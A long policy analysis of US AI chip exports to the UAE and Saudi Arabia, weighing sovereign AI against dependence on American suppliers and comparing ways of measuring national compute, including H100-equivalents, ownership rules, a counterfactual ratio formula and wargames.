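A state needs far fewer chips to watch its citizens than to build a frontier model. Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye and Dubai's Oyoon already connect thousands of cameras to software that recognises faces and interprets behaviour, according to CSIS. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* (2025) warned that the new chips could accelerate surveillance, military AI and influence operations if their owners chose to use them that way. The senators' letter also raised the risk of offensive hacking.

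The chips would probably help with all of these, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement would come from the deals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought tens of thousands of chips were enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis and even nuclear weapons modelling. El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000. They also doubted that export controls could keep a country below that level, since it could rent similar clusters remotely. The deals may help mainly by providing privacy, because a security service with its own chips can run programs that an American cloud company might notice or refuse.

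The effect on neighbours depends partly on concessions that have little to do with AI. The July 2026 rule also moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for military exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that this would end restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes and "better equip the UAE defense establishment". The change covers drones and rockets with a range of 300 kilometres or more, although many components still need authorisation. This change may affect the regional balance more than the data centres do over the next few years.

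Several neighbours have reason to care about chip exports to the Gulf. Iran cannot legally buy American chips, so every shipment there puts it further behind in computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that Gulf AI could erode Israel's regional military advantage, which the United States has long promised to maintain. In their other article, they suggested that Washington ask for limits on Gulf support for armed proxies. Such limits would matter to weaker states, which are more exposed than Israel to a richer neighbour with better drones and intelligence.

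The UAE is also gaining on Saudi Arabia, whose economy is more than twice as large but whose armed forces have no equivalent exemption. Smaller Gulf states may find it easier to join the Emirati effort than to compete with it. In June 2025, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined an AI infrastructure partnership backed by the Emirati investment company MGX. Soliman took this as a sign that the UAE was drawing its neighbours in.

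### What the Gulf governments want

Gulf leaders talk mostly about income after oil. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, now the Emirati president, told a government summit in 2015 that if the country invested well, it would celebrate when it shipped its last barrel of oil. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil, we will export data" (AI in Arabia, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares data centres to the Gulf's aluminium smelters, which also turn cheap energy into an export.

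Marks cites an estimate from KAPSARC, a research centre in Riyadh, that cheap power cuts the lifetime cost of a Saudi data centre by 30 percent, which looks too high. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 10 percent of an American data centre's revenue, so halving the bill would save less than 5 percent of revenue. KAPSARC also projects that AI could use up to 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity by 2030, at which point low power prices would become an expensive subsidy.

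The larger hope is that rent from foreign tenants will pay for Saudi Arabia to build its own industry. Marks contrasts Singapore, which spent thirty years turning foreign chip investment into local expertise, with Ireland, which has hosted American data centres for decades without developing much technology itself. Saudi Arabia has the money to follow Singapore's example, but he notes that it is spending far more on buildings than on research.

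Gulf governments also want to be important to both Washington and Beijing, and RUSI found that many would rather balance the two than choose between them. The UAE has accepted American conditions on G42, but MGX has invested in the French developer Mistral, and an Emirati university built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia buys Nvidia chips and keeps Huawei in its 5G network. Each extra partner that can supply something comparable makes it a little easier to refuse the others.

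The UAE's third aim is to provide AI to poorer countries. It has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and G42 is leading a similar deal in Vietnam. CSIS sees these projects as a way to spread American technology where China has had the advantage. They would also spread Emirati influence. An African ministry that ran its services through G42 would deal with Abu Dhabi over capacity and price, although Abu Dhabi would still have to get the chips from America.

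## The case that recipients stay dependent

Some analysts think the need for American chips limits nearly everything the recipients hope to do. In their view, a government that builds its own data centre to stop relying on Microsoft or Amazon ends up relying on Nvidia instead, and the ranking of states hardly changes. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners can configure their systems and set the rules for using them, but the chips, frontier models and cloud platforms remain American or under American control, even in data centres that local companies build and run.

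Companies have an interest in blurring the difference between autonomy and dependence. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), describes a market in "sovereignty as a service", in which technology firms sell local clouds and hardware bundles that appear to give customers autonomy but deepen their dependence.

A recipient that replaces a foreign cloud with foreign hardware does gain time, though. A cloud provider can lock a customer out within minutes, while a chip the customer owns can keep working for years after the seller stops selling. The value of that time depends on whether the recipient can use it to build something of its own.

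### The Sovereign AI Index

The best count of such efforts is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026 and updated in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and has material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The updated index lists 184 projects, of which 59 percent are for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data.

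About half of the projects have a known American partner. More than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country which builds a national data centre to escape American clouds only shifts its exposure to another layer of American technology.

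Investment in sovereign AI is much more concentrated than the projects are. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one project, but 40 percent of them have only one. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

Between April and August, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. This might mean that governments are finding ways to do without foreign companies, but the index can't show that, because a project with no disclosed foreign partner can still use foreign chips. A.X K1, a South Korean model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, lists only South Korean partners, yet the consortium trained it on Nvidia chips. A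 planned Spanish supercomputer for health research lists only Spanish and European partners, and its entry does not yet specify any chips, but they will probably be American.

The count also gives very different projects equal weight. A French supercomputer partition with 112 AMD processors counts as one project, and so does an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The count excludes private data centres without public backing, however many chips they hold.

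The investment totals are even less reliable. CNAS warns that they combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. For example, the listed budget for the Abu Dhabi cloud is $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 per chip, many times what such a chip costs. According to *United Arab Emirates*, a profile of the country's AI policy, $3.54 billion is the budget of Abu Dhabi's entire digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so most of it was probably meant for other things.

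The index is good evidence that American suppliers are present almost everywhere, but it does not measure how much any country could do without them or what the projects have produced.

### Ding's argument about adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading new technologies widely across the economy and society (summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025).

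Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, help a country rise when they spread widely through its economy, because they raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised their work around them. He thinks a country can rise by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits with some technologies, but not with these. In the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, even though Germany led the world in chemicals. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but America used computers in more of its economy. Ding attributes the difference mostly to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers instead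 of a few brilliant ones.

If Ding is right, a state that never trains a frontier model could still gain a lot of power by using other countries' models well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) applies this to middle powers, arguing that they can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (Wired-Gov, 2026) adds that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most purposes, such as manufacturing and healthcare.

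This seriously challenges the claim that dependence keeps the ranking fixed, but it doesn't show that exported chips change the ranking. A company in Dubai can use a model that runs in Virginia, so adoption does not require local chips, although they can improve speed and secrecy and make it easier to meet rules on where data must stay.

The size of a country's economy also limits how much power it can gain by adopting AI. Ding wrote about great powers, whereas the Emirati economy is less than 2 percent the size of the American one. If AI raised Emirati output by a tenth, the gain would equal less than 0.2 percent of American output. That would hardly affect the gap with the United States, but it could greatly change the country's position relative to Qatar or Oman.

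### Adoption in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The UAE uses AI more than any other country by the most widely quoted measure, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the UAE was first with 73.3 percent, and Saudi Arabia had climbed from 30th to 25th, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). South Korea, which also buys its most advanced AI chips from America, was 12th with about 41 percent. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, was 21st with 33 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

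The UAE's lead in AI adoption began before the chip deals, so the 2025 exports don't explain it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* put adoption there at 59.4 percent in the first half of 2025, before any chips from that year's agreements could have arrived. Microsoft credits early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use.

The measure also doesn't capture how intensively people use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company adjusts its own usage data for differences in devices, internet access and population. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as an engineer who works with AI all day, and Ding's argument is about the engineer. A company press release carried by IT Business Net's *The UAE's AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026) said that an Emirati business paying for an AI tool typically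 spent 268 dirhams (about $73) a month in the third quarter, enough for a few ordinary subscriptions. The figure comes from a single company and doesn't show what the largest employers spend, but it suggests that many firms use AI without having changed much about how they work.

The Emirati government may be further along. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) credits state coordination, long-term planning and public capital with speeding up AI development and adoption. Abu Dhabi wants AI in all of its digital services and the "complete automation" of government processes by 2027. Oracle, an American company, runs the new government cloud that is meant to support this while keeping sensitive data inside the emirate.

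South Korea is an even clearer example of how adoption and dependence can grow together. Its AI usage rate rose from about 31 percent in late 2025 to 41 percent by mid-2026. Microsoft links the start of the surge to OpenAI's GPT-5, an American model that was much better in Korean than earlier models.

### Models and specialists

All three countries have trained their own models. The UAE's best-known model is Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. The institute trained it on about 4,000 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and has since made Falcon Arabic, which was trained on text originally written in Arabic rather than machine translations. Saudi Arabia's Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 using ALLaM, a model with 34 billion parameters. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time.

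CNAS found that every sovereign model trained from scratch lagged far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide, and the computing used in training offers another comparison. A standard estimate multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data, and then by six. A.X K1 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The same method gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. A.X K1, South Korea's flagship of December 2025, therefore used about a tenth as much computing as an American model almost three years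 older, although better training methods will have made up part of the difference.

The exported chips could close some of this gap. SK Telecom used at most 1,536 of Nvidia's H200s, and G42's 35,000 licensed chips have more than fifty times that computing power. Once they are running, G42 will have more than enough to train a model the size of A.X K1. Reaching the frontier is harder because the cost of leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A state that buys one large cluster and no more soon falls behind again.

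Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Bilal Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, wrote for the Atlantic Council in June 2026 that talent remained the binding constraint on the region's AI efforts, and that none of those efforts yet amounted to frontier capability. This admission is more convincing because Baloch is otherwise optimistic about the Gulf and has a commercial interest in its success. Abu Dhabi has founded a university devoted to AI, and Saudi Arabia has invested in its science university, KAUST, but Baloch expects deep research capacity to take a generation to build.

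The UAE gained more AI workers than it lost in 2024, while South Korea lost more than it gained, according to LinkedIn data in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. But South Korea started with far more engineers. The consortium behind A.X K1 includes a game developer, a chip designer, a data company and two leading universities. This mix of expertise is close to what Ding means by skill infrastructure, and it is harder to buy than a data centre. Specialists who moved to Abu Dhabi for high salaries can also leave if they are offered more elsewhere.

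### The comparison with oil nationalisation

The Gulf states have escaped dependence on foreign companies before. For much of the twentieth century, American and British firms produced the region's oil under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas in return for royalties. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, and its output collapsed when British technicians left and foreign buyers stayed away. Saudi Arabia was more cautious, buying out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980 and keeping many of the American staff.

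Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, explain that oil producers still needed foreign expertise after they nationalised their industries, because their own workers had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machines while engineering and research stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training programmes to make workers more productive, but few trainees learned enough to run an oil operation themselves.

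The researchers see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia is training Saudi government and university scientists to develop and deploy models, and says it has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Much of its guidance on building sovereign models features its own software, NeMo. NeMo is free to try, but production use requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 35,000 chips would cost almost $160 million a year, though a large customer would surely negotiate a discount. Yew and colleagues suggest judging such programmes by whether people learn skills they could use with another supplier's products, which is a better test than counting graduates.

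Recipients of chips have less to bargain with than the oil producers did. Oil companies came to the Gulf because the oil was there, so a government that took over a field controlled something that foreigners needed and that would last for decades. AI companies come mostly to sell. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips from the supplier it had just expropriated.

Recipients are better off in another respect, because anyone with enough storage can copy an open-weight model, which is impossible with an oil field. Saudi Arabia also became very good at running its own oil industry over a few decades. Its engineers could learn to run data centres and train models in the same way, probably much faster. Learning to make advanced chips would be harder, since even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan.

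### Partial control

Supporters of sovereign AI can accept most of this and still think the effort worthwhile. CSET argues that countries build AI with "partial sovereignty" rather than choosing between full independence and full dependence. India develops models for its own languages while relying on American chips and clouds. Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology but keeps control of important data and applications. France has a serious model developer in Mistral, which still needs Nvidia's hardware.

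Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. They think most states cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace but can control where models run, what data they can access and who may use them. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on local chips can keep its queries in-house, and the developer has no practical way to withdraw the model. Customers of closed models lack these protections, and many lost access in June 2026 when Anthropic disabled its two most capable models worldwide after an American export order.

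Switzerland's home-trained model, Apertus, is a small example. It performs below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted version did this better than a version of Meta's Llama, a well-known American open-weight model. A weaker model that the user controls can be the better choice for a narrow task with secret data.

States that rely on Chinese open-weight models give up some capability on difficult work. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models on hacking tasks, with the closed models' safeguards switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A state that relied on it for cyber defence would be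 at a disadvantage. The gap matters much less for ordinary office work, and ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses at a fraction of the price.

States that build on open-weight models also depend on the developers who release new ones. Llama is the most common base for sovereign models, used in 14 of the 25 projects that name a base model, but the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Projects in the UAE, Egypt and Singapore already use Alibaba's Qwen. The American government made G42 remove its Chinese hardware, and it might object to Chinese models as well. A Gulf state that gave them up would lose its best protection against being cut off from American models.

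Partial control takes few chips. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, a common format. One GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight can hold a working copy. Serving a whole government would take many copies, but probably thousands of chips at most, far fewer than the Gulf states have asked for. Hundreds of thousands more would bring in revenue and allow larger training runs, but would add little to the state's ability to keep its essential services running without American permission.

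## How a shift in relative power is measured

How analysts measure power partly determines whether they conclude that a few hundred thousand more chips make the UAE stronger, and compared with whom. They can count the chips each state has, compare what happens with a deal to what would happen without it, build an index of national AI strength, or explore the consequences in a scenario or game. Counting comes first because the other methods mostly depend on it.

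### Converting chips to a common unit

Analysts convert old and new chips to H100-equivalents so that they can add them together. They look up how many arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, divide by the figure for an H100, and multiply by the number of chips.

The result depends heavily on which arithmetic they look up. Chips can store each number in 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared several Nvidia chips in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). By its figures, a GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers and has no 4-bit mode. If all of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year were GB300s, they would come to very different totals:

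| Basis of comparison | H100s per GB300 | Value of 500,000 GB300s in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed on both chips | 2.5 | 1.3 million |
| Total processing performance | 3.8 | 1.9 million |
| 4-bit speed on the GB300, 8-bit on the H100 | 7.6 | 3.8 million |

On total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, a GB300 scores 60,000 and an H100 about 15,800. The 8-bit comparison is the most cautious of the three. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no developer using the faster 4-bit mode to train large models, though some were beginning to use it to run finished models.

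The choice also affects comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogues about 500 large AI machines and warns that the H100-equivalent is "not a standardized measurement". In its data for March 2025, the American machines had 4.8 times the computing power of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic. The ratio was 7.7 in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its speed in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits. The ratios probably differ because more of the Chinese machines used chips without a fast 8-bit mode.

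Arithmetic speed is a weaker guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, because the chip often waits for data from its memory. By IFP's figures, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s does 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations per second as one with eight H200s, but moves data from memory 1.7 times as fast. *Inference Performance Index*, by Li (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this measure, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For a state that mainly wants to run agents, a total in H100-equivalents may therefore understate what it gained from buying the latest chips.

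### Deciding whose chips they are

Analysts then have to decide which state to credit with the chips. They can do this by territory, ownership, use or legal reach, and for the preliminary UAE agreement these four rules produce very different results.

| Rule | Chips a year credited to the UAE | Chips a year credited to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 500,000 | 0 |
| Ownership | 100,000 | 400,000 |
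| Use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal reach | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The UAE's share would be all of the chips if they are counted by location, but only the fifth that G42 would own if they are counted by owner. Both figures are the maximum the agreement would allow, not the number delivered so far.

The row for use is empty because the companies do not publish who rents their machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the American companies rented a quarter of their chips to Emirati customers and G42 kept all of its own. Emirati users would then have 200,000 chips, twice the ownership count. G42 could also rent its chips to an American developer, which would reduce the number available to Emirati users. The gap between owners and users is large worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But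 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier model developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI computing power goes to somebody other than those developers.

The legal reach rule counts each chip once for every government with authority over it, so 500,000 chips under both Emirati and American authority count as a million. Emirati police can enter the building that houses the chips, American export law still applies to any onward shipment, and American courts can give orders to the American owners. This rule comes closest to what people mean by control, but it can't rank the two states because it doesn't determine whose order would prevail.

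A country's position in the AI supply chain can depend on whether it is measured by where companies have their headquarters or by where production takes place. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the chain into 137 elements and compared the two measures. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor production is enough to establish government control.

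Some published rankings are wrong because they count data centres that nobody has built. Voronoi (2025), a website for data graphics, ranked the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That would make each chip worth over 120 H100s. It would also give the UAE more computing power than all the world's AI chips combined, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The UAE figure probably comes from a list by Epoch AI that includes planned machines. That list gives the full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, a "very rough estimate" of 20 million H100-equivalents. It separately lists 2.5 million for a phase of Stargate UAE, which is part of the same campus.

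### Epoch AI's shares by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tool released in October 2026, provides the most useful public estimates of where AI chips are. It reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips. The United States therefore leads China by about seven to one, and all other countries, including the Gulf states, share the remaining 18 percent.

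The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026). The same article says Epoch relies mainly on customs records. This works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so most cross a border on the way to a data centre. Epoch counts chips by territory, so a Microsoft chip in Abu Dhabi adds to the Emirati share.

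China's share of AI compute depends on the unit of measurement. 何 puts it at 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of their combined performance, because Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's ownership data, puts it at about 11 percent of the electricity the chips draw.

The American lead over China may well have grown since May 2025, but comparing these shares with Epoch's figures from that month can't establish by how much. In Epoch's figures, the United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one, compared with seven to one in the newer data. But the older figures come from the catalogue by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. It included about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's, and a single new entry could noticeably change a country's share.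 Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The customs data also have gaps, the largest of which is smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total. If the estimate for the chips that weren't smuggled is right, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead could be nearly twice as large at the low end of that range as at the high end.

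Epoch AI's data on chip sales also omit some chips and count others too early. The data cover five designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese, and Epoch AI cautions that delivered chips may take more time to go into service. That delay matters in the Gulf, where the first large data center buildings have only just been finished.

### Comparing the world with and without a deal

Country shares can't show what a deal changed. For that, one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. A simple ratio of American to Chinese computing power makes the comparison explicit. It needs six quantities:

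- U is the computing power American firms would have without the deal.
- C is the computing power China would have without the deal.
- E is the computing power exported under the deal.
- a is the fraction of E that American firms use.
- d is the fraction of E that would otherwise have gone into American data centres (displacement).
- l is the fraction of E that reaches China, through smuggling or remote access.

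Without the deal the ratio is U/C. With it, American firms lose dE at home and gain aE abroad, while China gains lE. The new ratio is

(U − dE + aE) / (C + lE)

To find out when this is larger than U/C, multiply both sides by the two denominators and cancel the terms that match. What remains is C(a − d) > Ul. For any l above zero, the American lead therefore grows only if

(a − d) / l > U / C

If nothing reaches China, the lead grows whenever a is larger than d.

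In an invented example, American firms have 100 units of computing power (U = 100) and China has 20 (C = 20). The deal exports 10 units (E = 10). American firms use 80 percent of these (a = 0.8), and half of the 10 units would otherwise have gone into American data centres (d = 0.5). American firms therefore lose 5 units at home and gain 8 abroad, which leaves them with 103.

| Case (illustrative) | American | Chinese | Ratio | Difference |
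|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 20 | 5.00 | 80 |
| Deal, 5 percent reaches China | 103 | 20.5 | 5.02 | 82.5 |
| Deal, 10 percent reaches China | 103 | 21 | 4.90 | 82 |

The tipping point is a leak of 6 percent, since 0.3 divided by 0.06 equals 5. A small leak matters because China starts from a much lower base. One extra unit raises China's total by 5 percent, and American firms would need 5 extra units to keep pace. As the American lead grows, a smaller leak is enough to reduce the ratio. At seven to one, close to Epoch's current figure, the tipping point in this example falls to about 4 percent.

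With a 10 percent leak, the American lead shrinks as a ratio but grows as a difference, from 80 units to 82. The ratio is probably the better measure if the two countries compete over how good their best models are, because capability tends to rise with each multiplication of computing power rather than with each added unit. The difference is more relevant to how many more customers American companies can serve than Chinese companies can.

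The condition does not include E, so the size of a deal affects how far the ratio moves but not in which direction. The direction depends on the terms, and a badly designed deal does more harm as it gets bigger. American companies would own 80 percent of the chips under the preliminary UAE agreement, but a would reach 0.8 only if they kept all of their chips for American use. The Qatar deal reserves two-thirds of the chips for American-operated data centres. With d still at 0.5, the tipping point for Qatar would be a leak of about 3 percent, half the figure for the UAE.

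Displacement alone can determine the result. If the supply of chips were completely fixed, as some critics of the Gulf deals maintain, d would be 1 and the ratio would fall to 4.9 even if no chips reached China. Analysts have little evidence for estimating d. Washington's 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires exporters to certify that they are not reducing supply to American customers, but IFP points out that the rule includes no method for determining this. Estimates of l are also indirect. Epoch AI builds one from reported cases of smuggling and another from the resale market inside China, then checks how much they overlap.

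The shifts in the example are also small. A move from 5.00 to 4.90 is a 2 percent change, far smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing power China already has. The formula is more useful for identifying which terms of a deal matter than for determining whether a particular deal moved the balance.

It also leaves out a good deal:

- **The recipient.** Whatever neither American firms nor China use stays with the host or its other customers. In the 10 percent case that is one unit. If the host had one unit before, its computing power has doubled, and the American lead over it has fallen from 100 to one to about 52 to one.
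- **China's response.** The formula holds C constant, although an American refusal might lead Huawei to sell to the Gulf instead.
- **Money.** The formula ignores Gulf investment in American data centres and the profits from chip sales.
- **Time.** The formula treats a chip that starts work a year late like one that starts today. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, over 5 percent of its lifetime value.
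- **Reliability.** It gives a chip in Abu Dhabi the same value as a chip in Texas, although a foreign government could shut off the first. Bargaining models deal with this by asking what each side would lose if the other carried out a threat.

### An applied case

The simplest case is a direct sale to China, because no American firm uses the exported chips (a = 0) and all of them reach China (l = 1). Such a sale always reduces the ratio. IFP tried to estimate the reduction for the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, when the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell it to China.

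IFP estimated how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 the United States and China would each obtain. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 sales to China, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The width of the first range comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the American advantage is 21 times. If developers learn to fully use the 4-bit mode, a B300 does three times as much work. Neither Huawei's chips nor the H200 has that mode, so the advantage would rise to 49 times. IFP expected the actual advantage to fall between these two figures.

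The second range also depends on how many chips China would buy. IFP ran nine export scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand and assumed that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies. Some scenarios also have manufacturers moving production from Blackwells for America to H200s for China, since both need much of the same memory and factory capacity. That is displacement, the d of the formula. The detailed results are 4.0 to 1.3 times at 8 bits and 6.7 to 2.1 times at 4 bits, so demand and supply together matter more than the number format. (The 1.2 in IFP's summary is slightly lower than the lowest of these figures, and IFP does not explain the difference.)

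The two headline ranges aren't quite comparable. The first is for a scenario with no smuggling, whereas the second is for one in which China smuggles in some Blackwells and also buys H200s legally. Part of the fall from 21–49 to 6.7–1.2 is therefore due to smuggling rather than the legal sales.

The estimates also cover a single year's production, which can change much faster than the total stock. Suppose the United States starts the year with 70 units and China with 10, a ratio of 7 to 1. If they add 40 and 2 units, a ratio of 20 to 1, the American lead in total stock rises to about 9 to 1. If they add 40 and 20 instead, a ratio of 2 to 1, it falls to under 4 to 1. The American lead is much smaller in the second case, but the difference is less extreme for total stock than for annual production.

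Washington decided to allow H200 sales to China. IFP later estimated that the resulting rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in 2026. This estimate is best read as an upper limit, since a permitted sale still needs a willing buyer.

### Composite measures of AI sovereignty

Chip counts leave out models, skills and electricity, so some researchers have proposed broader measures. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. Their model comes from defence planning, and they compare AI to air power, where a country that buys its fighter jets abroad depends on the seller, however good the jets are.

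The sovereignty measure consists of two fractions, each running from 0 to 1. The first is the share of the nation's computing power that comes from sovereign sources. The second is the share of the frontier models available to the nation that are sovereign, calculated separately for each generation. A separate measure of national power uses the nation's total computing power and the total number of frontier models it has in the latest generation, in the last three and in all generations together. Models acquired from abroad count towards power but not towards sovereignty.

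It helps to measure total computing power and sovereign share separately, because a chip deal can move them in opposite directions. Suppose a state owns 10,000 chips and rents none, so its sovereign share is 1. After a deal, it owns 20,000 and rents another 60,000 from foreign companies on its territory. It now has eight times the computing power, but its sovereign share has fallen to 0.25. A Gulf government might welcome that exchange and a French one might not, and the measure can't be used to decide which is right.

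The result also depends on which chips count as sovereign. The calculation above counted all the chips the state had bought from Nvidia. On a strict reading of the air power comparison, none of them should count, because the state could not replace them without a foreign supplier. Its share would then be 0 both before and after the deal. Almost every country would score close to 0 on that reading, so the measure would no longer distinguish between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Switzerland.

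Clancy and Naugle call both measures notional and have not calculated them for any country. The Sovereign AI Index from CNAS has real data, but it counts projects, so its data can't be used to calculate these fractions. For now, composite measures are a way to set out what a state wants from a deal, but nobody can use them to rank states.

### Scenarios and wargames

Scenario exercises fix some assumptions about the future and work out what follows. Europe 2031, a forecasting project on Europe's place in AI, offers one that includes the Gulf. It assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade, more than Europe. It supports this by counting almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in six countries, including 8.5 gigawatts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia combined, compared with the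 21 gigawatts it forecasts for Europe by 2031.

An exercise like this can show what would have to be true for the Gulf to overtake Europe, but not that it will. By the project's own account, multi-gigawatt plans outside the United States and Europe carry a higher risk of failure, and the Abu Dhabi campus, the largest on its list, is still mostly unbuilt.

Wargames add people who react to one another. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies. Each turn they choose policies and research priorities, and facilitators tell them the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly fell into destabilising races, reached international agreements that proved fragile, and found that much depended on cybersecurity.

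Games are good at exposing moves that planners have overlooked. A game about the Gulf deals might reveal that Washington has no good reply if Abu Dhabi quietly rents spare chips to a Chinese company during a dispute over something else. But games are poor evidence of how likely any move is. The facilitators write the rules, and if those rules make computing power decisive, the team with the most chips will tend to win. Running 43 games with the same assumptions does not test those assumptions. Players in a day-long seminar also don't face the domestic pressures of the leaders they imitate.

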